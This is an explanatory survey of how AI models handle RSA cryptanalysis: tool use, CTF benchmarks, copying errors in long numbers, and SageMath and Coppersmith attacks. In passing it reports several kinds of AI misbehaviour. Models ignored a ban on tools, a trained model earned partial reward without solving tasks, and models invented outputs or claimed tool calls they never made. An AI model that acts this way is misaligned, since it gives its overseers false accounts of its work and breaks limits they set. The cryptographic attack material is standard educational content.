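In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced research on 1024-bit RSA, an older key size that some systems still use. Kovacs reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources.

A forger can produce a valid RSA signature without factoring the modulus. To sign a number, the owner raises it to the secret exponent, and anyone can check the result with the public exponent. With the toy key, the signature of 2 is 162 and the signature of 3 is 181. Their product is 29,322, which is 150 modulo 187. This is the valid signature of 2 × 3 = 6, although the owner never signed 6 and the forger doesn't know the secret exponent.

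Real signature schemes format each message before signing it, so that products of signed messages are rarely valid messages. With some older formats, an attacker who collects enough signatures can still combine some of them to forge a new one.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that DeepMind's forgery takes four billion queries and that DeepMind cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. If each query is a request for a signature, a device that signs 1,000 messages a second would need about 46 days to answer them.

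A factor of 3.5 matters for 1024-bit keys, which are already within reach of a very large budget. It would make little difference to 2048-bit keys, because even if the same saving applied to them, factoring one would still take about 10^10 times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

This research differs from the September records, where agents helped people run a known algorithm on faster hardware. Smaller projects also use models as the September records did. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence describes using OpenAI's programming agent Codex to write a quadratic sieve for an inexpensive graphics card, aiming to factor the largest number possible in about a minute. In all these projects, the models contribute ideas or code and ordinary programs do the arithmetic, so their success is not evidence that a model can factor large numbers in text.

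Other recent work improves the theory of factoring but not its speed. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a way to factor large numbers quickly on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source of the rumour. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the papers prove the number field sieve's running time without relying on unproven assumptions. They contain no faster algorithm, so they don't change the recommended key lengths.

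The rumour persists, partly because US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reported that, as of 5 December, there was no public evidence that anyone had broken 2048-bit RSA.

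## What changes when the model can run code

A model that can run code doesn't have to work out modular powers and inverses in text. In the best-documented test on cryptographic puzzles, access to Python raised the number of solved runs from 7 to 58 out of 135.

### How the loop works

*ToRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason with code, uses a typical loop between the model and a code interpreter. The model writes text until it finishes a block of code. The surrounding software then pauses the model, runs that block and inserts the output into the text. The model continues from there, and either gives its final answer or writes another program.

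*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the approach to 2023, when researchers first had models write a program for a problem instead of solving it in words. One early method was PAL (program-aided language models). Later systems alternated between reasoning and running code, and coding agents learned to test and correct their own programs.

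### One line of Python

Decrypting the toy ciphertext by hand took seven multiplications, each followed by a division, and GPT-4.1 got the first step wrong. In Python, `pow(44, 23, 187)` does the whole calculation and returns 22. The function raises the first number to the power of the second and keeps the remainder after dividing by the third.

The same line works for a 617-digit modulus because Python automatically gives an integer more memory as it grows, as *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) points out. Writing out a ciphertext, a secret exponent and a modulus of 617 digits each takes about 620 tokens in total, whereas writing out the multiplications by the school method would take nearly a billion. Python then computes the result in well under a second.

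The three-argument form, `pow(44, 23, 187)`, reduces the number after every step, while `(44**23) % 187` computes the full power before dividing. Real Python, a tutorial site, describes the three-argument form as more efficient. Both give 22 immediately with the toy key, but with a real secret exponent the full power would have more than 10^600 digits, so no computer could store it.

The function also finds modular inverses when the exponent is −1. `pow(7, -1, 160)` returns 23, the toy key's secret exponent, and `pow(44, -1, 67)` returns 32, the result of the four divisions in Euclid's algorithm. If `c1` and `c2` are the two ciphertexts in the BlueHens challenge, `pow(c1, 37, n) * pow(c2, -26, n) % n` recovers the message as a number.

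### Addition with and without Python

In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually added the numbers in a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 100 digits.

In the remaining errors, the model either didn't use Python or got the right sum from Python but copied it incorrectly into its answer. Bie and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

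Code also helps when a problem takes several steps. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained to answer the same questions in words, with a Python program, or with a program in Lean, a language for checking proofs. As the number of operations rose from two to six, the accuracy of models answering in words fell from 69% to 11%. With either type of program, accuracy never fell below 86%. Accuracy with Python and Lean differed by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the choice of language seems to matter much less than running the steps as code.

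### Fifteen challenges, three setups

The most detailed measurement for cryptanalysis is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* by Iordache (2026). It uses 15 of the 150 CTF challenges that Wang and colleagues collected, and compares three setups:

- With no code, the model could read the challenge files but had to do everything else in text.
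- With Python only, it could also run programs, but only with the libraries that come with Python.
- With the full toolkit, it could also use the internet and install any library or command-line program.

Three models attempted each challenge three times in each setup, for 405 runs in total. A run ended after five minutes or 25 steps. In the setup without code, Iordache had to repeat the ban on tools at every step, because the models tended to ignore it after five to ten steps. With the full toolkit, the prompt forbade looking up solutions, and the logs contained no visits to sites that publish them.

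The thesis gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of solved runs out of 45.

| Model | No code | Python only | Full toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| All three, out of 135 | 7 | 58 | 53 |

Without code, the models together solved two of the 15 challenges at least once. With Python they solved nine, and with the full toolkit they solved ten.

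| Type | Challenges | Runs per setup | No code | Python only | Full toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 7 | 63 | 0 | 36 | 34 |
| Lattice | 2 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Homemade cipher | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Classical cipher | 2 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Stream cipher or hash | 3 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without code, the models scored zero on RSA, as the error rates for long multiplication would suggest. But exact arithmetic can't explain the whole gain, because Python also let the models decode files, try many keys and test their guesses. The thesis doesn't separate these effects. Between 29% and 49% of the runs without code reached the time limit, and Iordache notes that models in this setup got stuck rereading the challenge files.

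Classical ciphers, which replace or rearrange letters, need little arithmetic. Claude 4.5 Haiku solved one, Greek Cipher, in all three attempts without code. Together, the three models solved it in five of nine attempts without code, four with Python and two with the full toolkit. Iordache suggests that installing tools interrupted an analysis the models could do in text, but with so few runs the decline may be due to chance.

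### When more tools got in the way

Access to every available library and program made the overall result slightly worse. The RSA total fell by only two runs, as a gain on one challenge offset most of the loss on the other six. On BabyRSA 2019, the models succeeded once in nine runs with Python alone and eight times with the full toolkit, because they could install SymPy, a mathematics library with a function for finding the next prime. On the other six RSA challenges, solved runs fell from 35 to 26.

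On the nine challenges that the models solved in both setups, successful runs also took longer with the full toolkit, averaging 82.7 seconds compared with 68.8 with Python alone. Some models tried to install packages with malformed commands, or spent time looking for specialised programs that didn't exist, even though a few lines of Python would have been enough.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, reputedly the smallest model, lost the most. Its successful runs took 11.2 steps on average, up from 9.4, and two of its 45 runs crashed. Grok 4.1 Reasoning needed fewer steps, 7.2 instead of 8.2, because it used library functions as shortcuts. Iordache proposes that below some threshold of reasoning ability, extra tools take up more of a model's planning than they save.

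This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, resting mainly on seven fewer successes for Haiku and two more for Grok 4.1 Reasoning. The overall difference between the two setups is five runs out of 135, or 3.7 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 6 points even if every run were independent. Nine runs on the same challenge are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

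The gain from no code to Python is much too large to be chance, but its size depends on the choice of challenges, and Iordache mainly chose ones where tools should help. The rise from no successes to nine out of nine on the homemade cipher comes from a single challenge. The models were also fast or compact ones from 2025, and a stronger model might lose less time on installation. Installing the libraries in advance, as Iordache recommends for tasks that need them, would avoid much of this problem.

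### Training a model to use Python

A model also has to learn to wait for a program's output. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small model to do this in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns high scores more likely. This requires many tasks that a computer can mark.

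Their system, Random-Crypto, generates such tasks automatically. It picks one of 50 types of challenge, such as a Caesar cipher or an RSA key with small primes, chooses random parameters and encrypts a random flag. A language model adds a short background story. Because the system generates the flag, it can check every answer. Muzsai and colleagues generated 5,000 challenges for training and another 50 for testing, which they checked by hand.

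The trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, could call Python up to four times per challenge. At first, it often wrote a working program but made up an answer in the same message, which ended the attempt before the program could run. The right flag earned 1 point, code that ran without errors 0.5, a correctly written call 0.2 and a correctly formatted answer 0.1. The model lost points for inventing outputs or flags. Training used only easy challenges, because on harder ones the model learned to earn partial points without finding the flag.

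Over about 250 training steps, the share of programs that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly within the first 30 steps. The share of challenges solved rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. The finished model solved 88% to 90% of the test challenges at least once in eight attempts, depending on whether training included hints.

The size of the improvement is less clear, because the results table implies a starting score of 10% while the paper's introduction gives 35%. The table may be comparing different sets of challenges, since the final scores are for the easy challenges and 10% is also the untrained model's score on the full set of 50. The trained model was also inconsistent. Even the most consistent version solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of eight attempts.

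Muzsai and colleagues also tested other models on the 50 challenges without training them. These are the shares of challenges each model solved at least once in eight attempts, without hints.

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% |

OpenAI's o3 gained far more than the other models when given Python, so Python is much less useful to a model that uses it badly. But some of o3's gain may have come from a higher token limit. Models with Python could write 8,192 tokens instead of 4,096, and the lower limit often cut off o3's reasoning.

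The training carried over only modestly to other tests. On picoCTF, a set of 120 general security challenges, the best versions solved 18% at least once in eight attempts, up from 10% or less. On the multiple-choice questions by Wang and colleagues, one version reached 19% and the others stayed at 3% or 4%. Guessing randomly among eight options would score about 66% over eight attempts. The models were therefore failing to give usable answers, and the scores are a poor measure of their knowledge of cryptography.

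Larger projects have trained models to use code for mathematics in a similar way. *ReTool* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning led a model to run code earlier in its reasoning and made its responses about 40% shorter. The model also began to correct its own programs.

### Deciding when to call

Even a model that can use a calculator well may not use it when it should. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to square 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits and let them decide whether to use a calculator.

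| Model | Used the calculator | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 56% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% |

The calculator would have corrected 656 of Mistral's answers, but Mistral did not call it for 305 of them. Llama called it every time and still got every answer wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute Llama's errors to how it used the tool or its output, since the same calculator worked for the other models.

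The benefit was smaller on word problems with large numbers, where a model must also work out what to calculate. GPT-OSS-120B got 65% of these right when it could choose whether to use the calculator. When Wu and colleagues forced Llama to use it, the model corrected 10 answers but got 219 problems wrong that it had solved on its own.

Other models call tools too often. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve unaided. Telling models to use tools sparingly reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. When the researchers asked Llama to consider first whether it needed a tool, it described calls without ever making a valid one, so its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

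Models seem to contain the information they need to make better decisions about when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues could predict fairly accurately, from a model's internal activity before it started to answer, whether it would fail without one. In cryptanalysis, calling a tool too often is safer than calling it too rarely, because a short Python calculation takes almost no time and a single wrong digit can ruin the result.

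Training can directly improve a model's decisions about when to call a tool. Mohsenvand trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to call the Sketchpad arithmetic system when a reply needed exact calculation. After training, the model made the call in 99% of such cases, up from 81%. But it still set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems, and it got fewer school mathematics problems right than before.

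### What the interpreter leaves to the model

Mohsenvand proved that when a system combines several calculations and every call returns the right result for its input, a wrong final answer requires a wrong input to at least one call or a mistake in combining the results. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore no greater than the sum of the probabilities of these two failures. Ordinary integer arithmetic in Python is exact in practice, so only these two failures remain if the model makes the call.

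A mistake in the program can produce a wrong answer even when Python does all the arithmetic correctly. In the toy key, the secret exponent is the inverse of 7 modulo 160, but a model might use the public modulus, 187, by mistake. `pow(7, -1, 187)` returns 107, which is the correct inverse modulo 187, since 7 × 107 = 749 = 4 × 187 + 1. Using 107 to decrypt 44, the model would then run `pow(44, 107, 187)` and get 88 instead of the original message, 22.

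Python doesn't report a mistake like using the wrong modulus, because the program still runs normally. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, which *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* names as a common risk, the program stops with an error message and the model can try again. By the end of Muzsai and colleagues' training, 56% of programs ran without errors, but the model solved only 30% of the challenges.

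The model also has to supply the inputs, unless the program reads them directly from a file. It then has to interpret the output and often copy it into its answer.

*Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally claimed to have called a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell a made-up result from a real calculation, but a log of the programs that ran can show whether the tool was called.

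An exact program can also require too much computation. Muzsai and colleagues saw their model try to list every six-character string, which used up all the memory and crashed the environment. Hints sometimes made this worse for small models by leading them to try every possibility.

For RSA, one more line of code can catch many of these mistakes. `pow(88, 7, 187)` re-encrypts the wrong answer and returns 11 instead of the ciphertext, 44, while `pow(22, 7, 187)` re-encrypts the correct answer and returns 44. But this check runs only if the model writes it.

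## Copying long numbers into and out of code

A model that uses Python for arithmetic usually still has to write the numbers into the program, one token at a time. It can make transcription errors by changing, dropping or repeating digits. In ordinary text, a reader can often spot a wrong letter because the word no longer makes sense. The digits of an RSA modulus look random, so a reader can't spot an error from the surrounding digits, and the program runs as usual.

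Copying a 617-digit modulus takes about 206 three-digit tokens. If a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, independently of the others, about 2% of its copies contain an error. For a modulus and two ciphertexts of the same length, the figure is 6%. Agents also tend to rewrite their programs, and a model that writes the modulus into ten versions of a script has a 19% chance of miscopying it at least once. It may then attribute the failure to another change in that version.

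### What one wrong digit does

Suppose a model copies the toy modulus 187 as 183. Factoring 183 gives 3 × 61, so the model computes the private exponent modulo 2 × 60 = 120 instead of 160. The inverse of 7 modulo 120 is 103, and `pow(44, 103, 183)` returns 35 instead of the original message, 22. Re-encrypting the answer doesn't expose the mistake if the program uses the same wrong modulus, because `pow(35, 7, 183)` returns 44, the original ciphertext. With the true modulus, `pow(35, 7, 187)` returns 18, which doesn't match the ciphertext.

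With a real key, the attack is more likely to find nothing. Miscopying one digit changes the modulus by 1 to 9 times a power of ten. No large prime divides that difference, so neither of the true primes can divide the miscopied modulus. For example, 187 and 209 have the common factor 11, but 183 and 209 have none. A model may then conclude that the keys don't share a prime and abandon the right attack.

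A sound modulus has no small factors, but a miscopied one usually does. For example, 183 is divisible by 3. Dividing by the primes below 1,000 would expose about four in five single-digit errors. However, a solver who doesn't suspect a copying error might mistake the small factor for the flaw the puzzle-setter intended.

### Lists of 28-digit decimals

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) directly measured how accurately models copy numbers into code. They gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers and asked for Python code that contained every number exactly. The numbers in their sample prompts have 28 digits each, so 100 of them contain about as many digits as four and a half 2048-bit moduli. In one batch, the code only had to assign each number to a variable, while in the other it also had to add the numbers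 up. The models made 1,100 attempts at each length in each batch.

| Numbers in the list | Perfect copies, assigning only | Perfect copies, assigning and adding | Most numbers copied in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 39% | 100 |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 269 |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 271 |

In some attempts at the longer lists, models copied only some of the numbers. In 45% of attempts at 300 numbers and 57% at 500, they produced text that contained none of them. The median attempt by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 300 numbers included 214 of them, but a quarter of its attempts included none.

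Isolated copying errors don't explain this collapse. In the 100-number lists, Llama 3.3 70B copied 99.7% of the individual numbers correctly, and 66.5% of its lists were perfect. At that accuracy per number, more than a third of its 300-number lists would have been perfect. Haque and colleagues suggest that models lose their place in the list, and that the partial copies may have hit a limit on output length. They did not examine the raw outputs, so they can't say how many numbers the models miscopied and how many they left out.

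These results concern long lists, and a single 617-digit integer is much shorter and has no separate items to skip. The test also included no leading closed models. The best model tested, gpt-oss-120b, copied every 100-number list perfectly.

### Random strings and repeated ones

A newer test is closer to copying a single long integer. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The models copied random strings almost flawlessly. A random string of 1,000 letters carries more than twice as much information as a 2048-bit modulus, so this is good evidence that leading models can usually copy such a modulus.

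The test is too small to measure rare errors, because each model copied only 50 strings of each kind and length. A model that made an error in 2% of its copies would have a 36% chance of getting all 50 right. A tokenizer may also split letters differently from digits.

The same models often failed on strings with long runs of one letter, either stopping too early or continuing too long. When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 b's, it once wrote 79,984 characters.

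*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models copy partly by position and partly by matching. To match, a model finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the source and writes the token that follows. After writing 482 and 915, for example, it looks for 482 915 in the source. If that pair occurs twice, the model may continue from the wrong place.

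They tested this by repeating a short block of characters until the string was 1,000 characters long, then changing some characters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were all less accurate when more of the blocks remained intact. The three models also made errors when converting lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. Some of these measurements came from simulated oscillations, which repeat the same values.

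Matching works well for a random modulus because there is only about a 2% chance that any pair of neighbouring three-digit tokens occurs twice in 617 digits. Some deliberately weak keys are harder to copy. For example, if both primes are slightly larger than 10^150, the modulus contains two runs of well over 100 zeros, and a model could easily write the wrong number of zeros.

Smaller models also have trouble with random strings. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues had three open models copy synthetic strings in the style of OpenSSH login keys. Qwen3-4B copied 54% exactly, Qwen3-8B 67% and Ministral-8B 43%. In one failure, the model changed a capital P to a lowercase p in the middle of a string.

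Such an error can't be seen in the text, but it often shows in the model's internal scores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that errors were concentrated where the right token and its closest competitor had almost the same score. Their add-on, CopyGen, uses this finding. Once the output matches part of the source, CopyGen proposes the next stretch of the source, adjusts the model's score for each token, and accepts the proposal up to the first token that still scores too low. This raised the share of exact copies to 75%, 90% and 100% for the three models. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with a closed model over the internet.

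### From the output to the answer

Models can also miscopy a number after the program has finished, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did when copying correct Python sums into its answers. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this step with agents that used PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator. Because PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it.

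The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions. In one setup, they received the simulator's report as text, shortened if it was very long. In another, they received an index and had to open the report themselves. With the index, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not read the report in 42% to 60% of their runs. They mostly relied on a second output file they had defined themselves, which gave the same values to more decimal places.

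For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, which was wrong. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in 26 of the 35 runs where cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it in one of 35.

To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers restarted GPT-5.2 several times from the same completed runs. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report as text and 61.8% with the index. Telling the GPT models to take the value from the report largely solved the problem, and they then answered correctly in about 99% of the runs where they had seen the right value. Telling them to round correctly didn't help, and GPT-5.2 still cut off the digits instead of rounding in 17 of 25 such cases.

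An RSA attack involves no rounding, but similar errors are possible. A program may print the primes, the secret exponent, and the message as both a number and text, and the agent has to answer with the right one. Long output makes this harder. Wang and colleagues cut off any output beyond 4,096 characters, which leaves room for six 617-digit numbers but not seven. Petrova, Mazniak and State, cited by Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, found that agents rarely ask for the rest of a tool response that is too long to show at once.

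### Reading numbers from files

The most reliable way to avoid copying errors is to keep long numbers out of the model's text. Wang and colleagues provide helper scripts for 68 of their 150 CTF challenges, 48 in Python and 20 in SageMath. In the BlueHens challenge, helper.py contains the five numbers from output.txt. The model writes `from helper import *` at the top of its program, and Python loads the numbers exactly.

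The scripts exist mainly because some files are too long for a model to read in full, but they also remove most of the copying. Another 74 challenges have no helper script, but in these the solver's program exchanges data with a running server and can receive the numbers directly. The models' success rates on these challenges are therefore weak evidence of how well they copy numbers.

A program can also save the result, so the model doesn't have to copy the flag into flag.txt, the file where the agents had to save it. The BlueHens flag contains "th4", where this style of spelling usually has "th3", and a model copying the flag could easily write "th3" instead.

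A program that reads the numbers from output.txt has to assign them in the order main.py printed them, because they have no labels. If it swaps the two ciphertexts, the attack fails even though every digit is right.

By default, current versions of Python also raise an error when converting between integers and decimal text if the number has more than 4,300 digits. Python's developers introduced this limit in 2022 because conversion time grows faster than the number of digits, so attackers could overload a server with very long numbers. The limit doesn't affect arithmetic or hexadecimal text. A 617-digit modulus is well within it, but the product of seven such moduli has about 4,315 digits. Programs that search many keys for shared primes often compute products like this, and printing one in decimal stops the program with an error. The command `sys.set_int_max_str_digits(0)` removes the limit.

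### Checking the copy

If the number appears only in the conversation, the model has to write it at least once. It can save that copy in a file, check it, and load it into every later version of the program. Checking the length is simplest and catches most dropped and repeated digits. Checking remainders catches other errors, as the copies of the toy modulus show.

| Copy of 187 | Error | Digits | Remainder on division by 9 | Remainder on division by 11 |
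|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | none | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | one digit changed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 178 | two digits swapped | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1887 | one digit repeated | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Comparing remainders after division by 9 doesn't catch swapped digits, because swapping them doesn't change their sum. Using 11 instead catches every error that changes a single digit or swaps two different neighbouring ones. The SHA-256 checksum turns text of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, and in practice any change to the text produces a different result.

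All these checks compare the model's copy with a reference value, which must be computed from the original number. Haque and colleagues recommend loading long data from a separate file where possible, and otherwise including the expected length or checksum in the program so that the program can test the data.

The usual checks against the public key are multiplying the primes or re-encrypting the message. These also catch copying errors, but only if the program takes the modulus and ciphertext from the original source. For example, if 187 is miscopied as 183, the factors 3 and 61 pass a check against 183 but fail one against 187.

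## Writing attacks in SageMath

Python's `pow` function covers the arithmetic of RSA itself, but many published attacks also need polynomials, elliptic curves or lattices, which Python lacks. SageMath has all of these built in. Its language is close enough to Python that many lines run in both, but some of them give different results.

### What SageMath adds to Python

In SageMath, a programmer states once which ring the numbers belong to, instead of asking for the remainder at every step of a modular calculation as in Python. A ring is a set of objects with exact rules for adding and multiplying. `R = Zmod(187)` creates the ring of integers modulo 187. SageMath then reduces every result in `R` automatically, so `R(44)^23` gives 22, the toy message.

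Polynomials can take their coefficients from any ring, including the integers modulo n. For example, x^7 − 44 has a root at x = 22 modulo 187, because 22^7 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 187. Decrypting an RSA ciphertext c with public exponent e and modulus n means finding a root of x^e − c modulo n. SageMath finds such roots easily when the modulus is prime, but when it is a product of two large primes, the usual method has to factor the modulus first.

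SageMath also calculates with points on elliptic curves. `EllipticCurve(GF(11), [1, 6])` creates the curve y² = x³ + x + 6 modulo 11, which has 13 points, including the point at infinity. Adding the point (2, 7) to itself gives (5, 2). Many signature and key-exchange systems use such additions on curves with around 2^256 points.

A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a set of vectors. For example, three times (1, 60) minus (0, 187) is (3, −7), which is much shorter than either vector. Lattice reduction finds short combinations like this, even for dozens of vectors whose entries have hundreds of digits. The standard algorithm is LLL, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, and SageMath runs it with one command, `.LLL()`.

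### Powers, roots and remainders

The *Afterword* to SageMath's official tutorial explains that SageMath rewrites `^` as Python's power sign, `**`, before running the code. In SageMath, `2^10` is therefore 1,024, as it usually is in mathematics. In Python, `^` is exclusive or (xor), which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Since 2 is 0010 and 10 is 1010, Python's `2^10` is 1000 in binary, or 8.

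SageMath reads `^` as exponentiation in commands typed at its prompt and in files ending in .sage, but not in ordinary Python files, where it means bitwise XOR. In the forum thread *caret interpreted as bitwise operator not power*, a user loaded a file called f.py containing `o = 10^6` and got 12. Renaming the file f.sage solves the problem. With the toy key, `44^23 % 187` gives the message 22 in SageMath but 59 in Python, which is an equally plausible remainder.

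The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Pasting Python code into SageMath turns every xor (`^`) into a power, and many ciphers use xor and puzzle-setters usually publish their source code in Python. SageMath's operator for xor is `^^`.

Division also differs, because SageMath keeps 2/3 as an exact fraction while Python converts it to a floating-point number with about 16 correct digits. The same rounding affects square roots. In Python, `math.sqrt((10**17 + 1)**2)` returns 10^17 instead of 10^17 + 1, while `math.isqrt` returns the exact root.

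Exact arithmetic matters for the cube-root attack on short messages, where the public exponent is 3 and the ciphertext c equals m³ for message m. For m = 10^17 + 1, the obvious Python expression, `c**(1/3)`, gives a number more than 200 too low. The relative error is tiny, but the result does not recover the message. SageMath's `c.nth_root(3)` returns the exact root, or raises an error if c is not a perfect cube.

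In SageMath, an element of the integers modulo n prints like an ordinary integer but follows different rules. Modulo 187, 45/2 is 116, because 2 × 116 = 232, which is 45 modulo 187. The toy key's secret exponent is the inverse of 7 modulo 160, and `d = Zmod(160)(7)^-1` gives 23. Some attacks use the integer 7 × 23 − 1 = 160, but `7*d - 1` gives 0 because d is still an integer modulo 160, where 160 equals 0. Converting d to an ordinary integer first, with `7*ZZ(d) - 1`, gives 160.

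Polynomials follow the same rules. The polynomial 77x + 1 has degree 0 modulo 77, since the coefficient of x becomes 0.

### Coppersmith's method

In 1996 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to find a root of a polynomial modulo n without factoring n, provided the root is small enough. It applies when an attacker already knows most of a secret. Suppose a sender always encrypts the same sentence followed by a new code, with the public exponent 3 and no random padding. The message is a known number a plus a small unknown x, and x is a root of (a + x)³ − c modulo n, where c is the ciphertext.

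The documentation of SageMath's function for this, `small_roots`, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. In SageMath's *Dense univariate polynomials over Z/nZ, implemented using NTL*, the modulus is N = 10,001 and the polynomial is

f(x) = x³ + 10x² + 5000x − 222.

At x = 4 the polynomial's value is 20,002, which is 2 × 10,001, so 4 is a root modulo N. It is not a root in ordinary arithmetic, so standard methods cannot find it. Coppersmith's method constructs another polynomial that has the same root in ordinary arithmetic.

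Any whole-number combination of f(x), N, Nx and Nx² is also a multiple of N at x = 4. One such combination is

g(x) = 10001x − 2f(x) = −2x³ − 20x² + x + 444.

The coefficients of g are so small that for any x between −10 and 10, g(x) lies between −4,454 and 4,454. The only multiple of 10,001 in that range is 0, so g(4) must equal 0. Solving g(x) = 0 in ordinary arithmetic gives 4 as the only real root.

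Finding g is a lattice problem. The coefficients of each polynomial form a vector, and any integer combination of the polynomials that has small coefficients corresponds to a short vector in the lattice these vectors generate. Before running LLL, the program multiplies the coefficient of each xⁱ by Xⁱ, where X is the largest root it should find. With this scaling, short vectors correspond to polynomials that stay small over the whole range up to X.

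For a cubic polynomial, these four starting polynomials are enough to find roots up to about N^(1/6), which is 4.6 here. The textbook chapter *Coppersmith's Method and Related Applications*, which uses the same example, points out that LLL often does better than this guarantee.

Coppersmith raised the limit by working modulo a higher power, N^m. As May explains in *Lattice-based Integer Factorization*, the starting polynomials are then x^j × N^i × f(x)^(m−i), all of which are multiples of N^m at the root. For a polynomial of degree δ there are about n = mδ of them. The volume of one cell of their lattice is about N^(δm²/2) × X^(n²/2), and LLL finds a vector whose length is roughly the nth root of that volume. The method works if this length is below N^m, which simplifies to

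X < N^(1/δ).

In the example, the limit rises to about 21. With a 2048-bit modulus and exponent 3, an attacker who knows two-thirds of the message can recover the rest, nearly 700 bits, though trying every possibility would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The method also finds roots modulo an unknown factor of N. If the factor is at least N^β, the limit becomes N^(β²/δ). A prime of an RSA key is about half as long as the modulus, so β is about 0.5, and an attacker who knows the first half of the prime's bits can recover the rest.

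Better programming can't raise the exponent 1/δ. Coppersmith tried to improve it, and *Cryptographic applications of capacity theory* (2016) quotes his report that "we always fail". Oliveira Marques (2026) notes that later work proved the exponent optimal for methods of this type. An attacker can still guess a few more bits and run the method for each guess, but each extra bit doubles the work.

### When SageMath returns an empty list

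The function `small_roots` returns a list of the roots it finds. If the bound is too low, or the lattice is too small for the bound, LLL still produces a polynomial, but that polynomial may not have the wanted root, in which case the list is empty. SageMath does not report an error because an empty list is also the correct result for a polynomial with no small root.

The default bound is much lower than the theoretical one. According to SageMath, it is

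X = ½ × N^(β²/δ − ε), rounded up, with ε = β/8.

For the example with N = 10,001, the bound is 4, just large enough to include the root. For a 2048-bit RSA modulus, the formula gives the following limits on the unknown part of a message.

| Public exponent | Theoretical limit | SageMath's default |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 683 bits | 426 bits |
| 5 | 410 bits | 153 bits |
| 7 | 293 bits | 36 bits |
| 11 | 186 bits | 0 bits |

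For degree 8 and above, the exponent in the formula is zero or negative, so the default bound is 1 for any modulus. A model using the textbook bound N^(1/δ) would predict that the attack works on a 100-bit unknown with public exponent 11, but the default call does not guarantee finding a root that large.

*Trouble with sage small_roots* (cptYossarian1234, 2018), a forum post, describes a case of this problem with a modulus of 55,555 and a root of 2. SageMath found no root at degrees 6 and 7, where the theoretical limits are about 6 and 5 but the default bound is 1. The user had checked the theoretical condition and believed the documented one also held.

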